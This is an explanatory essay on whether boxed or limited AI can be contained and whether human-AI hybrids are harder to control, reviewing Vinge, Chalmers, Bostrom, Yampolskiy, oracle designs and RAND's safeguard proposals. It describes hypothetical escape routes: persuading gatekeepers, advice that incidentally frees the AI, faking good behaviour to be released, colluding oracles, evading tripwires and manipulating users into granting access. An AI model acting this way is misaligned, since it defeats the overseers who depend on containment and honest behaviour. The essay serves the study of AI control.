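# Can a boxed and limited AI be reliably contained, and are human-AI hybrids harder to control?

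## What it means to box an AI, to limit it at creation, and to join it to a person

AI boxing, or containment, means running an AI on a computer system that cuts off or narrowly restricts its contact with the outside world. It is one of the oldest proposals for making a powerful AI safe. Another is to limit the AI at its creation, by designing or training it so that there are things it cannot do, does not know or does not aim at. A developer can use both at once. Most of the debate about them concerns superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human in nearly every intellectual task. No AI publicly known in 2026 fits that description, but people have debated how to control one for some sixty years.

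In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good reasoned that a machine cleverer than any person could design even better machines, so the first one would be the last invention people need ever make. He added the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Gizmodo noted that people who quote the passage almost always omit this condition. It requires the machine to cooperate in its own control, and the people taking its advice need some reason to believe it.

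The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) discussed confinement, built-in rules and technologically amplified humans in his essay *Technological Singularity*.

### Boxing

*Thinking inside the box* (Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, 2012) defines an oracle as an AI that does not act in the world except by answering questions. One example is an AI on a computer with no network connection, where a person types questions and only the AI's text answers leave the machine. That person is a gatekeeper, as is anyone else who decides what access the AI gets.

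*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) considers an AI that can exchange only text messages, inside an outer box as strong as engineers can make it. The AI could still use the messages to talk somebody into changing the computer system around it, which limits how secure the whole arrangement can be. The paper then adds a second, deliberately weak box inside the strong one. An AI whose abilities were approaching a dangerous level could break out of the inner box and reach a button that shuts it down. The paper proposes giving the AI the aim of pressing that button. This kind of box works as an alarm, and it depends on the AI's aim, which is a limit set at creation, as much as on a wall.

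An oracle affects the world through its answers, even if it has no goal of escaping. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) notes that advice can change the outcome it is about. For example, an oracle that forecasts a bank run may start one.

In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers imagined a stricter box, in which an AI lives in a simulated world while people watch from outside and never speak to it. He thought a superintelligence would get out even of that. The boxes in daily use are much looser. They are sandboxes, isolated computing environments in which developers test or train current models. Many of these models are agents, AIs that work through the many steps of a task on their own and use tools along the way. To learn how an agent behaves with tools, a developer has to give it some, and each tool creates another opening in the sandbox.

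*AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) describes a sandbox by eight components: the system under test, its environment, the boundary, the inputs that experimenters can vary, the monitors, the means of intervening, the records, and the residual risk, which is whatever crosses the boundary outward despite the controls. For the typed-question AI, the boundary is the missing network connection plus the rule that only text gets out. The conversation log is a monitor, and the power switch is a means of intervening. The residual risk includes any answer that leads someone to act unwisely.

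### Limits at creation

Suppose a developer wants a model that can teach chemistry but cannot help anyone make a nerve agent. Before training, the developer removes the relevant texts from the data. If this works, the finished model lacks that knowledge, whoever asks and whatever it has access to, and a stolen copy would have the same gap. A box would leave the knowledge in the model and control who could get at it. The limit also has different weak points from a box, since the model might work out the missing material from the chemistry it does learn, or find it later with a search tool.

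A developer can limit more than an AI's knowledge. Chalmers's example was an AI that answers questions or carries out set tasks but has no goals of its own. A developer might also try to shape an AI's goals directly, such as by giving it a lasting aversion to building more capable successors.

Chalmers drew the general distinction between internal constraints, which concern an AI's internal structure, including its capacities and values, and external constraints, which concern the relations between the AI and ourselves. Limits at creation are internal constraints, and boxing is an external one. The distinction is useful because two quite different systems could fit the description of the typed-question AI. One answers questions because it has no other aim, while the other would do much more if only the box didn't prevent it. A gatekeeper reading their answers might see no difference between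 them until the box failed.

*Containment Verification* (2026) draws nearly the same line for current systems. Some methods act on the AI itself, such as red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults, and training on human feedback. Any assurance these methods give depends on how the AI has learned to behave. Other methods act on the software layer between the AI and everything outside it. The paper's own method is of this second kind, a mathematical proof that the layer lets through only permitted actions, whatever the AI outputs. The proof covers only that layer, while the sandbox, the core of the operating system and the hardware underneath get ordinary auditing.

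The two schemes do not match exactly. *Containment Verification* groups monitoring of an AI's written reasoning with the methods that act on the AI, while Chalmers would presumably have called such monitoring external, because it doesn't change how the AI works.

### Four kinds of hybrid

A hybrid is a person or group and an AI so closely joined that they act as one system. Boxing and limits at creation are both hard to apply to a hybrid. Boxing separates the AI from people, but here the box would also have to hold a person who walks about freely. Limits at creation depend on a developer who decides what goes into the system, and no developer designed the human half.

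A person and an AI can be joined more or less closely. In *Cognition spaces*, Solé, Seoane and colleagues (2026) sort these pairings by how complex the AI is, how much control the human keeps through feedback, and how deep the exchange between them is. In an "instrumental" hybrid, such as a person with a robot vacuum cleaner, the machine is simple, there is little exchange, and the human is in charge. A "co-operative" hybrid pairs a person with a capable AI that remains separate, and the pairing lasts only as long as their goals stay compatible. In an "integrated" hybrid, perception, control and decision-making are spread across the person and the AI.

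Only hybrids in the integrated class clearly act as one system, and tight coupling alone does not determine who is in control of them. In some, the human can still monitor and correct the whole system. In others that are just as tightly coupled, correction has broken down, as when an isolated user has grown attached to a chatbot that constantly encourages them.

The most literal kind of hybrid is a person with an implanted brain-computer interface, a device that passes signals between the brain and a computer. In March 2026 China's medical regulator cleared NEO, a coin-sized implant made by Neuracle Medical Technology, for commercial sale. It was the first invasive interface for movement that any country had cleared for routine use outside a trial, according to *Government Strategy Is Shaping the Global Brain-Computer Interface Race* (Platt, 2026). NEO sits on the membrane that covers the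 brain and helps people with spinal cord injuries move a hand using a robotic glove. Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, had 21 people enrolled worldwide in January 2026, according to The Debrief's *Neuralink Reaches 21 Patients as Elon Musk Continues Push*. *Living life through a brain-computer interface* describes a man with the paralysing disease ALS who used a speech and cursor implant at home, on his own, almost every day for nearly two years.

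It is a stretch to call any of this a merger with an AI. In *The Merge*, the journalist Ashlee Vance describes Neuralink's first recipient, Noland Arbaugh, as a man with AI fused into his brain. By Vance's own account, though, the implant reads electrical signals from the motor cortex, and software decodes them so that Arbaugh can move a cursor by intending to move it. Devices that also send signals into the brain are less developed. The German company CorTec has one that reads and stimulates the brain to help people recover movement after a stroke. In April 2026 the US regulator granted it closer contact with reviewers, which Platt notes is not an approval. Some people have brain implants in 2026, but there is no sign yet of one that feeds a powerful AI's reasoning into its owner's decisions.

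A person who works continuously with an AI agent has no hardware in the skull but has a far more capable partner. For example, an analyst's agent might read incoming documents, draft replies, propose the next task and keep a record of what the two did last month, with the analyst approving most of its work. Hybrids of this kind already exist in 2026. Solé and colleagues trace them to large language models, which combine high complexity with rich exchange in a way that few earlier systems did. Whether a given pair is co-operative or integrated depends on how much of the decision-making now happens through their exchange. The analyst can still physically separate from the agent immediately by closing the laptop.

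A human-AI hybrid can also have many members, as when people and AI run an organisation together. Vinge suggested in 1993 that designers of office networks should regard a connected group as "a combination organism". Loose versions exist, and Solé and colleagues count loosely coupled organisational systems among their co-operative hybrids. An organisation whose decisions no longer come from identifiable people matters more for control. Nobody has settled when a company that uses AI becomes one that AI helps to run, so a count of such organisations would depend mostly on the definition.

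No emulated or enhanced human mind exists in 2026. Chalmers used the name "human-based AI" for superhuman systems made by emulation or enhancement. An emulation would be a computer model of a particular brain, accurate enough to behave as that brain did. One method he described is to freeze a brain, slice it, record the neurons and their connections layer by layer, and load the result into a computer. Enhancement would raise a living person's abilities beyond the human range. The implants of 2026 are medical and aim to restore abilities lost to injury or disease. Platt reports a Pentagon statement that Chinese military researchers are examining brain interfaces for cognitive enhancement in soldiers, but that research has not led to a product.

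Emulations differ from other human-AI hybrids because an emulation need not contain a separate AI. It would also be software, so a developer could in principle box it. Boxing a person with an implant would require physically confining them.

### What would make containment reliable

Most boxes will hold something for a while. Containment is reliable if its chance of failing stays very low over the whole period, and across all the systems, that it has to cover. That is a much harder standard than it may sound. Suppose that each box has a probability *p* of failing in any one year, and that failures are independent of one another. With *N* boxes running for *T* years, the probability of at least one failure is

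1 − (1 − *p*)^(*N* × *T*)

If each box has a one in 1,000 chance of failing in a given year, the chance that at least one of a hundred boxes fails within ten years is about 63%. To keep that chance below 1%, each box would need a yearly failure rate of about one in 100,000.

Treating box failures as independent is a simplification. Boxes of the same design share its flaws, so for the same *p*, many are more likely to fail together, but the chance that at least one fails is somewhat lower. The value of *p* would also change if the AIs inside became more capable.

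The risk of escape adds up across boxes, which counts against plans that rely on many of them. In *Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol*, Negozio (2025) proposes keeping several very different superintelligences in separate boxes and having them check one another's proofs that they share human aims. Negozio lists the combined risk of escape as a limitation of the plan, but also assumes working boxes from the start and leaves others to engineer them.

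"Can AI be contained?" may mean any of three questions: can a box hold a present-day model, can it hold a superintelligence, or can it hold every such system permanently? People often treat these as one question, although they require different evidence.

Researchers can get direct evidence about present-day models by testing sandboxes and studying the containment failures of 2026. But the results do not generalize far. Singh and colleagues propose that a claim about deployment should be no stronger than the weakest piece of evidence it needs. If a model stays inside a sandbox for a week of testing, the test supports a claim only about that model, in that sandbox, under those conditions.

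There is no superintelligence to test, so answers to the second question rest on argument and on extrapolation from weaker systems. Vinge and Chalmers both answered no. If a present-day model escapes a box, a more capable one probably could too, unless someone has repaired the box in the meantime. But a present-day model's failure to escape is little evidence that the box would hold a more capable one. It is therefore consistent to trust a sandbox with the models of 2026 and expect it to fail against a superintelligence.

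Containing every such system permanently depends on people as well as engineering. Each developer would have to use the box, maintain it, and keep using it when releasing the AI looked profitable. Even a flawless design would not guarantee that a competitor in another country had installed it.

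## The view that a far more capable AI cannot be kept in a box

Vinge wrote in 1993 that confining machines of greater than human intelligence is "intrinsically impractical", and he offered a thought experiment to show why. He was disagreeing with Eric Drexler, an early writer on nanotechnology, who expected such machines but thought people could confine them, examine what they produced and use it safely. Chalmers, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy later reached conclusions similar to Vinge's with different arguments. All four had in mind an AI far beyond human ability, and much of the argument's force depends on that.

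### A prisoner with time to think

Vinge asks the reader to imagine being locked at home, with only a limited data link to captors who think a million times more slowly. While a captor spends one minute reading a message and typing a reply, the prisoner lives through almost two years. Vinge thought the prisoner would surely find a way out within some years of their own time, and five of those years would be less than three minutes for the captors.

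The exact speedup matters little. If the prisoner thought only a thousand times faster than the captors, one day for them would still give the prisoner 2.7 years to plan.

Vinge also suggested how the prisoner might get out. In one version of the passage, quoted in *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016), the prisoner comes up with "helpful advice" that incidentally sets them free. This could work even if the walls were perfect, because the captors keep the prisoner for advice, will act on some of it, and may not foresee its combined effect. They could check each piece first, but they check at their own speed, so a week's review gives the prisoner another 19,000 years to think.

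Extra thinking time may not be enough for the prisoner to escape. The prisoner learns about the outside world only through the data link, at the captors' pace, and thinking faster does not speed up experiments there. A prisoner who did not know how the lock worked, or what the captors feared, might not be able to work it out by reasoning alone. Vinge's version makes escape look easier than it might be, because he asks readers to imagine themselves in the house, and they already know a lot about houses and people.

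Vinge thought speed was the less important advantage. He called a human-like mind running very fast "weak superhumanity", and guessed that it would burn out within a few weeks of outside time. "Strong superhumanity" would be a better kind of mind. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would reach any human insight in a thousand years. Presumably it would not, so speed helps only a mind that could already plan an escape. Vinge found it hard to say what a strongly superhuman mind would be like, so his numerical argument covers only the fast human-like mind. But if that mind can escape, it is hard to see why a better one could not.

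### Why a leakproof box would be pointless

Chalmers was more hopeful at first. According to *The leakproof singularity*, a blog post about his 2009 talk, he presented simulated worlds as both the most plausible and the safest route to superintelligence. The post lists his rules: create the AI inside a simulation, give it no external input, go slowly, and allow no "red pills", named after the pill in *The Matrix* that lets people out of a simulated world. In his 2010 article, he still recommended these rules but no longer believed they could contain a superintelligence.

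Chalmers concluded that a truly leakproof box is either impossible or pointless. Suppose engineers write the laws of the simulated world so that nothing an AI does inside it can carry anything out. That world might stay sealed if nobody ever looked at it, but then it would be useless. To benefit from the AI, somebody has to observe it, and information leaves the box when what they see affects what they think and do.

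He next considers the people outside, who will presumably have some way to give the AI more access, such as a connection to the internet or to machines, because many of the benefits of a very capable AI depend on it. The AI could therefore get out by influencing their decision, without breaking any safeguards. If it can talk to people, it can tell them about the diseases it would cure and how many patients will die while they hesitate. A superintelligence could work out how human minds operate and choose the messages most likely to get it released. According to LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, even people playing the part of the AI have sometimes talked human gatekeepers into letting them out.

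Forbidding conversation would not solve this. An AI that had read enough human writing could predict how its observers would interpret its behaviour, and then behave, inside its own world, in whatever way would lead them to open the box. The observers might believe they were watching it act naturally.

This is why Chalmers added that information must not leak in either. The AI should get no messages or texts about people, and its world should contain as few clues as possible that anybody designed it. He doubted that even this would be enough, because some quirks of design would remain and a superintelligence might plan around the mere possibility that it had designers.

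Current language models do not meet this condition because developers train them on enormous amounts of human writing, the source of most of their abilities. Removing the psychology textbooks would make little difference, since novels, letters and online arguments also show what people want and what persuades them. To meet the condition, a developer would have to train the AI on something else entirely. Programs have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level by playing against themselves, starting from the rules alone. But this training teaches a program nothing about medicine or law, and people want AI to help with those subjects.

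The first step of the argument is weaker than it may sound, because information can leave a box without the AI leaving it, and the amount of information matters. Chalmers suggested in *The Singularity*, a reply to his commentators, that superintelligent beings could run millions of simulated universes at little risk if they left them unobserved and only gathered statistics at the end. He thought observed simulations were the dangerous ones. Human keepers could also choose to look less. An AI that gives one yes-or-no answer a day sends out at most 365 bits a year, roughly the information in a few lines of English. That is far too little to make a persuasive case, but still enough to do harm if the question is whether some machine is safe to switch on.

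### Bostrom's verdict: a box buys time

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) divides methods of controlling an AI into capability control, which limits what the AI can do, and motivation selection, which shapes what it is trying to do. Boxing is a form of capability control. Bostrom considered several such methods and found problems with each. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) uses the same division, then argues from the theory of computation that strict containment is impossible.

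John Danaher summarised his objections to boxing an AI for the IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies. A physical box may have weaknesses that nobody has thought of, and people may trust it too much. The box also makes the AI less useful, which its sponsors may not accept. A box that restricts information still has gatekeepers, and a clever AI might trick them, although this would be harder if the AI could answer only yes or no.

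Developers could also stunt the AI, for example by giving it slow hardware or little data. The AI may overcome a mild handicap, but a severe one would leave them with ordinary software. Bostrom thought an AI given only facts about peptide chemistry might infer a good deal about other subjects, like the chemistry model that works out what its developer removed. Chalmers had the same worry about clues in the design of a simulated world.

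Tripwires are tests and detectors that shut the project down if the AI tries to breach its box, becomes too capable, or shows suspicious changes in its internal workings. Bostrom thought them useful during development. But an advanced AI might get past them in a way nobody expected, and developers might disable them after too many interruptions.

The most elaborate of these methods works by reward. Suppose the AI's only final goal is to receive certain secret strings of numbers, or tokens, which its makers will destroy if it tries to seize them. The first token gives it 99% of all the value it could ever get, the second gives it 99% of what remains, and so on. Everything after the first token therefore adds up to only 1%. Suppose also that the AI believes misbehaving carries at least a 2% risk of losing the next token, while cooperating keeps the risk below 1%. Misbehaving is then worth at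 most

0.98 × 0.99 + 0.01 ≈ 0.98

even if it secures every later token for certain. Cooperating throughout is worth about 0.99, so the AI cooperates.

The result depends heavily on the 2%, which is the AI's own estimate of the chance that its keepers will catch it and withhold the token. A superintelligence might think the chance much lower. The scheme works only if the keepers can still control the AI, which is what the scheme was supposed to ensure. Bostrom also worried that the AI might take dangerous precautions because it distrusted the people handing out the tokens or feared that someone would replace those people. He also doubted that people could tell whether the AI's work was good for them.

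The reading-group notes *Superintelligence 20* summarise Nick Bostrom's view: capability control is a short-term measure, and at some point people will have to choose an AI's motivations. In a 2015 TED talk, he said nobody should be confident of keeping a superintelligence locked up forever, since even human hackers find bugs all the time and talk employees into giving up their account details. "Sooner or later, it will out," he said, so he argued that it needs to share human values when it does.

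The word "forever" makes this claim easier to defend, because with any constant yearly risk, containment will almost certainly fail eventually, however capable the AI is. But the risk would fall if the keepers found and fixed faults faster than the AI improved, and rise if the AI improved faster. Bostrom expected it to rise, with good reason if the AI was going to become superintelligent while its keepers stayed the same.

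In *Bostrom should modify his standard reply*, a comment on the talk, a LessWrong reader agreed with Bostrom but thought it more important that even a perfect box would not stop somebody else from releasing a dangerous AI. Another reader answered that this is a separate reason to work on an AI's values and does not show that boxes fail. The second reader was right about the logic, but the first point still matters for what a box can achieve, because the time it provides is useful only if people do something with it. *Superintelligence 13*, from the same reading group as the earlier notes, compares capability control to slowing down AI research, which helps while people look for something better. It adds that this may be too pessimistic, because a contained AI might help bring about a more stable situation.

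### Yampolskiy's case against partial control

Yampolskiy (2020) makes the broadest version of the argument in *On Controllability of AI*. He thinks humanity cannot remain safely in control of a superior intelligence while benefiting from it. Part of his case is that computer scientists normally check whether a problem can be solved before they put resources into solving it, but he found no proof, or even a rigorous argument, that this one can be. He admitted that people who call AI uncontrollable had not offered proofs either. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) still described the matter as unknown, with scholars on both sides.

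Yampolskiy also argues that control and safety conflict. Suppose a passenger in a self-driving car says, "Please stop the car!" Under what he calls explicit control, the car stops at once, in the middle of the highway. Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, it stops at a gym without being asked, because it judges that the passenger would benefit from a workout. The more the car relies on its own judgement, the less the passenger decides. Keeping people in charge is not safe, because they can give unwise or malicious orders, but an AI that overrules them takes away their control. A gatekeeper with a boxed AI is near the explicit end of this scale. Even if the box works perfectly, a good outcome depends on what the gatekeeper asks for and does with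 the answers.

Yampolskiy accepts that some kinds of control may work in some situations, but thinks partial control will usually be insufficient. Where humanity's existence is at stake, he writes, "there is no such thing as partial safety". This is hard to accept literally, because cutting the chance of extinction from 10% to 1% would be an enormous achievement, which supports the case for partial containment. The claim makes more sense as a point about learning from mistakes. Engineers usually make things reliable by repairing them after they fail, and nobody can repair a box after an extinction. Yampolskiy says that people may get several attempts at the easier control problems but only one at the hardest.

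Yampolskiy concentrates on the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because he expects technology to reach it eventually and reasons that anyone who could control it could also control simpler systems. But a failure to control the hardest case would not show that easier ones are uncontrollable. His own example of an easy case is a fixed program that plays noughts and crosses, which people can check line by line and control completely. He leaves the cases in between, which include every AI model in use in 2026, to future work.

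### How much depends on the gap, and on wanting to leave

Yampolskiy quotes the researchers Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter, who write that control may be nearly impossible if the difference in intelligence is large and the AI is trying to escape. Not every step of the argument depends on both conditions.

| Step | Needs a very large gap in ability? | Needs an AI that tries to leave? |
|---|---|---|
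| Using or observing the AI lets information out | No | No |
| People can release it and have reasons to | No | No |
| The AI can predict what would persuade them | Not for occasional success | No |
| The AI acts on that prediction | No | Yes |
| It almost certainly succeeds | Yes | Yes |
| Vinge's prisoner out-plans the captors | Yes, in speed | Yes |

The first two steps are true even of an ordinary chatbot. A useful box always has an opening, and people may widen it for reasons such as profit, without any encouragement from the AI. These steps alone do not make escape likely. The claim that escape is nearly certain depends on the AI being far more capable than the people containing it and also trying to leave.

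Chalmers defines the gap as very large, with a superintelligence as far beyond the smartest humans as humans are beyond a mouse. Mice presumably could not keep a person prisoner by outwitting them. But intelligence alone cannot overcome every physical barrier, and a genius at the bottom of a deep well still needs someone outside to help. This is a reason to take Chalmers's version more seriously than any account of escape through clever engineering, because his AI gets out through the people who listen to it.

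The science writer Brian Clegg, reviewing Bostrom's book, wanted more thought given to simply pulling the plug, at the power station if necessary. In his talk, Bostrom gives a partial answer, which is that people may depend on the system by then and that an intelligent adversary would anticipate the attempt. Only the second point assumes that the AI is far more capable than people and resists them. Dependence alone can make a system hard to switch off, as it does with the internet today.

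An AI "wants" to leave its box only in the sense that leaving would serve its goal. Bostrom has argued that leaving would serve a very wide range of goals, since more resources and freedom of action help with almost anything. Sceptics such as the computer scientist Yann LeCun reply that machines will have no built-in desire to preserve themselves. This doesn't fully answer Bostrom, whose AI would protect itself as a means to some other end. Everitt and Hutter give a better reply, which is that designers decide the AI's goals. An AI that only tries to help people achieve their own goals is not a threat, however intelligent it is. But designers need a box mainly when they are unsure whether they have built such an AI, and then they cannot rule out that it will try to leave.

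A box is therefore most useful for an AI with uncertain goals and only moderate abilities, as Chalmers conceded. He thought people could reasonably expect at least an initial period in which they could observe early systems without giving them control over the world. He considered virtual worlds almost certainly safer than robot bodies, and wanted developers to use them. He also pointed out that the keepers can slow down the computer that runs the simulation. That removes much of the speed advantage Vinge described, because the AI thinks a million times faster only if its keepers supply the hardware and run it at full speed. But slowing it down means getting less useful work from it, and a competitor might keep its own AI at full speed.

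Chalmers saw the box as a place to examine an AI before deciding whether to let it out. In his reply to the commentaries, he doubted Yampolskiy's view that people should never release the AI, even if they have reason to believe it is benign. He thought someone would probably produce an unconfined AI anyway, and that it would be better if the first one were benign. But his own argument makes the examination less trustworthy, because if a superintelligence can behave in whatever way will get it released, its good behaviour in the box is weak evidence of good intentions. Good behaviour is stronger evidence when the AI is less capable, because it is less able to fake it.

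### Could an isolated mind become superintelligent?

The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen, one of the commentators on Chalmers's article, objected that an isolated mind could not become superintelligent, because intelligence depends on a body that acts in a rich environment. If he is right, an AI kept in a sealed box from the start would stay limited, and any AI that became superintelligent would have done so through contact with the world.

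Heylighen's argument would support boxing only for an AI that spent its whole development inside the box. Developers could still build an AI in the open and box it afterwards. It is also not obvious whether language models count as isolated, since they learn without a body but from an immense record left by people who had bodies.

Chalmers answered that if a body and a culture are crucial to intelligence, designers can supply them. They could put the AI in a robot among other intelligent systems, or simulate its physical and cultural surroundings along with its brain. Heylighen had also suggested that an AI without values would improve more and more slowly until it levelled off. Chalmers replied that Heylighen's only stated reason was that values need a rich environment, which designers could provide.

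This seems adequate as a defence of the possibility of superintelligence, but it makes the AI harder to contain. A robot living among people is not boxed at all. An AI in a simulated culture modelled on the human one would learn about humans, which Chalmers had said must not happen. To prevent this, the designers would have to invent a different culture, rich enough to produce a superintelligence, and keep their own habits of thought out of it.

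## The view that containment can be good enough for limited systems and purposes

Defenders of containment usually want useful work from a particular system at an acceptably low risk, not a box that holds every superintelligence forever. An early example is Drexler's proposal to confine superhuman machines and examine their results. Vinge, who described the proposal in order to reject it, called it Good's ultraintelligent machine "with a dose of caution" and said the confinement could be physical or consist of rules.

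Whether Drexler's plan works depends largely on how well people can check the machine's answers. Some answers are far easier to check than to find. If a confined machine gives two prime numbers whose product is supposed to be a particular 600-digit number, anyone can check by multiplying them on an ordinary computer, however clever or hostile the machine is. But if the machine recommends a banking reform whose effects will take ten years to appear, the examiners can rely on little except their own judgement. The plan is therefore more convincing for mathematics than for politics. Even a correct answer can do harm, as those two primes would if the 600-digit number protected a bank's messages.

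Vinge used the story of the prisoner to argue against physical confinement. He also argued that rules strict enough to be safe would leave a machine clearly less able than one without them, so competition would favour the more dangerous machines. A box also makes a machine less able, which is a good reason to doubt that everyone will confine their machines. But a laboratory that accepts a less able machine may still get what Drexler promised.

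### An AI that only answers questions

The oracle in *Thinking inside the box*, an AI that only answers questions, is close to Drexler's plan. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom studied it because controlling a superintelligence in general had proved considerably harder than people expected. They found serious difficulties even in this narrow case, and concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous.

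Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, looked for designs that would work even if the sceptics were right about almost everything. They assumed that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, values escape above any other outcome, and could give at least one answer that would eventually lead to its release. However, they also assumed that the box itself is perfect, so the oracle can affect the world only through its answers.

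One design, the counterfactual oracle, answers as if nobody will read the answer. Its operators ask it to predict something they can measure later, such as a company's share price in three months. Usually they switch it off as soon as it has answered, give it no reward, and only then read the answer. But occasionally, at random, an automatic system hides the answer from everyone, waits for the outcome, and rewards the oracle for accuracy. Since only hidden answers can earn a reward, the oracle gains nothing by writing something persuasive. Its best policy is to predict as accurately as it can what will happen if nobody sees the forecast.

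This also helps with self-fulfilling forecasts, such as when an oracle starts a bank run by predicting one. If the bank would survive without a forecast, the counterfactual oracle predicts that it will survive. The disadvantage is that people read most of the forecasts, so the world they live in differs from the one the oracle describes.

Armstrong and O'Rourke showed the difference in a small simulation. They trained a simple neural network to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. When a forecast was public, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 if the network publicly forecast 6. The network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on public ones.

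The design suits only some questions. To ask whether a medical treatment works, the keepers must be willing to test the treatment whenever the system hides the answer. They also mustn't then put the same question to another oracle. If the first oracle expected them to, it might forecast a world in which somebody had read the second one's answer. Most importantly, the argument assumes an oracle that cares only about its reward for that one episode. No box can guarantee this, because it depends on how the oracle was built.

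Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design limits how much the oracle can say. The oracle can give only answers from a list, and its keepers list only those they think could not lead to its release. In the extreme case, it answers a single question with yes or no, which conveys one bit of information and is unlikely to get the oracle out.

A hundred yes-or-no answers can form 2^100 different messages, about 1.3 × 10^30, which is too many for anyone to inspect for dangerous ones. In a smaller example from Armstrong and O'Rourke, the keepers are confident that any 5-bit message is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers and so needs 10 bits. They might ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. Each half is one of 32 messages they consider safe, but together the halves can form 1,024 messages that nobody has checked. If the keepers cannot confirm that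 the first half is right before they run the second oracle, the two oracles might collude.

The figure of 2^100 is an upper limit. If every question has one right answer and the keepers check every answer, the oracle cannot choose among those messages without making mistakes that the keepers would notice. It can choose freely only when people cannot check its answers, and those may be the questions they most want a superintelligence to answer.

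Limiting the number of bits also limits what the keepers can get from the oracle. Specifying a protein of 100 amino acids, each of which can be any of 20 types, takes 433 yes-or-no answers. At one answer a day, the keepers would wait more than fourteen months for the oracle's design, and they might not fully understand the molecule it chose. If they designed the protein themselves and only want to know whether it will work, they need one answer.

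Tight limits therefore work best when people already have a set of options and need help choosing between them. For example, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest asking an oracle which research project on a list is most likely to succeed. Its keepers could fund that project and another chosen at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice did than the random one.

### Repeated use and the cost of a failure

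A system that is safe enough to use once may not be safe enough to use every day. If each use has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failure, 1,000 independent uses carry a 63% chance of at least one failure, and a busy system could reach 1,000 uses in an afternoon. To keep the chance of any failure below 1% over a million uses, the failure rate would have to be about one in 100 million per use. Testing could hardly establish a rate that low, because it would take hundreds of millions of trials without a failure. The uses are also unlikely to be independent. If the first thousand were all easy cases, success on them is weak evidence that the system will be safe in a hard one.

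Whether a 63% chance of failure is acceptable depends on how much harm a failure would do. It would be intolerable if a failure could kill everyone, but many businesses would accept it if the worst result was an afternoon of lost work. The best argument for containing AIs with limited purposes is that the people who deploy them can often reduce the harm from a failure even when they cannot make failure rare.

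Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), writing for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, recommend this approach. They focus on where people use an AI, what it can reach and what it has permission to do, because researchers still understand too little about how an AI's abilities and tendencies lead to a loss of control. They say the people deploying an AI should ask whether its task requires each resource, and grant only the permissions the task needs. For example, an assistant that drafts replies to customers needs to read their letters but not to issue refunds or delete accounts, so a malfunction would result in a bad draft.

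The same limits would be useful even for an AI with good aims. Stix and colleagues expect that AIs would still malfunction occasionally if researchers solved the alignment problem of getting AIs to pursue what people intend. For example, an AI trying to tidy someone's files can still delete the wrong ones.

But limited purposes tend to expand. Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic pressure to bring AIs into more important work, with more access and broader permissions, and they warn that future AIs might manipulate users into granting even more. An assistant that drafts replies saves more time if it can also send them, and more if it can issue refunds. Each step may be reasonable, but the original safety argument was about an assistant that could only write drafts.

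### Limits that apply to any intelligence

Michael Vermeer and Chad Heitzenrater, of the American research organisation RAND, make a bolder case for containment in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?* (2025). They hypothesise that reliable safeguards are feasible even against a superintelligence, because it would still have to obey the limits of computation, information theory and physics. They want to treat a superintelligence as security engineers treat any other attacker, by stating what they assume it can do and then building defences out of components whose strength comes from mathematics or physics.

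Vermeer and Heitzenrater illustrate this with two people, Alice and Bob, who exchange a message that an AI called AIvan is trying to read. As they give AIvan greater abilities, up to inventing new physics, Alice and Bob add more defences. The last is a one-time pad, a string of truly random bits as long as the message. Alice flips each bit of her message where the pad has a 1, and Bob flips those bits back using his copy.

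Suppose AIvan intercepts the bits 101. If the pad was 000, the message was 101, and if the pad was 101, the message was 000. Each of the eight possible three-bit messages matches exactly one pad, and all eight pads are equally likely. AIvan therefore learns nothing from the intercepted bits about which message Alice sent, however intelligent it is.

This shows that some things would be impossible even for a superintelligence. AIvan could still try to find a copy of the pad, or persuade Bob to reveal the message. The keepers of a boxed AI also have a different problem from Alice and Bob, who want to keep a secret from AIvan. The keepers want to hear what their AI says, and encryption cannot help them decide whether to act on it.

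Vermeer and Heitzenrater do discuss persuasion. They reply that it is never certain to work, that an AI risks detection by trying it, and that a system can require several people to agree. For example, if an AI had a one in ten chance of persuading any one keeper and needed to persuade three, its chance of success would be one in 1,000. This assumes that the keepers decide independently, which they would not do if they heard the same argument and then discussed it.

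The two researchers do not expect a perfect defence. They want defences that make an attack slower and more expensive, and above all more likely to be noticed. Detection can make an enormous difference. If an AI's attempts each succeed once in 1,000 times and nobody ever notices the failures, it will almost certainly succeed eventually. But suppose each attempt also has a one in ten chance of exposing the AI, and that the keepers then shut it down for good. The chance that it ever succeeds, however long it keeps trying, is

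0.001 / (0.001 + 0.1) ≈ 1%

This works only if the people containing the AI respond in time. In another RAND paper, Vermeer considers how people might fight a rogue AI that has already spread around the world, and concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to be reliable. Disrupting the internet would severely damage essential services and probably would not stop the AI completely. Building a specialised AI to hunt down the rogue one is still speculative, and people might lose control of that AI too. Detection is therefore much more useful while an AI is still trying to escape than after it has succeeded.

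Vermeer and Heitzenrater present all this as a hypothesis that researchers still have to formalise and test. The hard part will be showing that the limits apply to the tasks an AI would need to carry out to cause harm. An attacker who cannot solve a problem exactly may succeed with a rough solution or find a way to avoid the problem. No known method protects a power grid as completely as a one-time pad protects a message.

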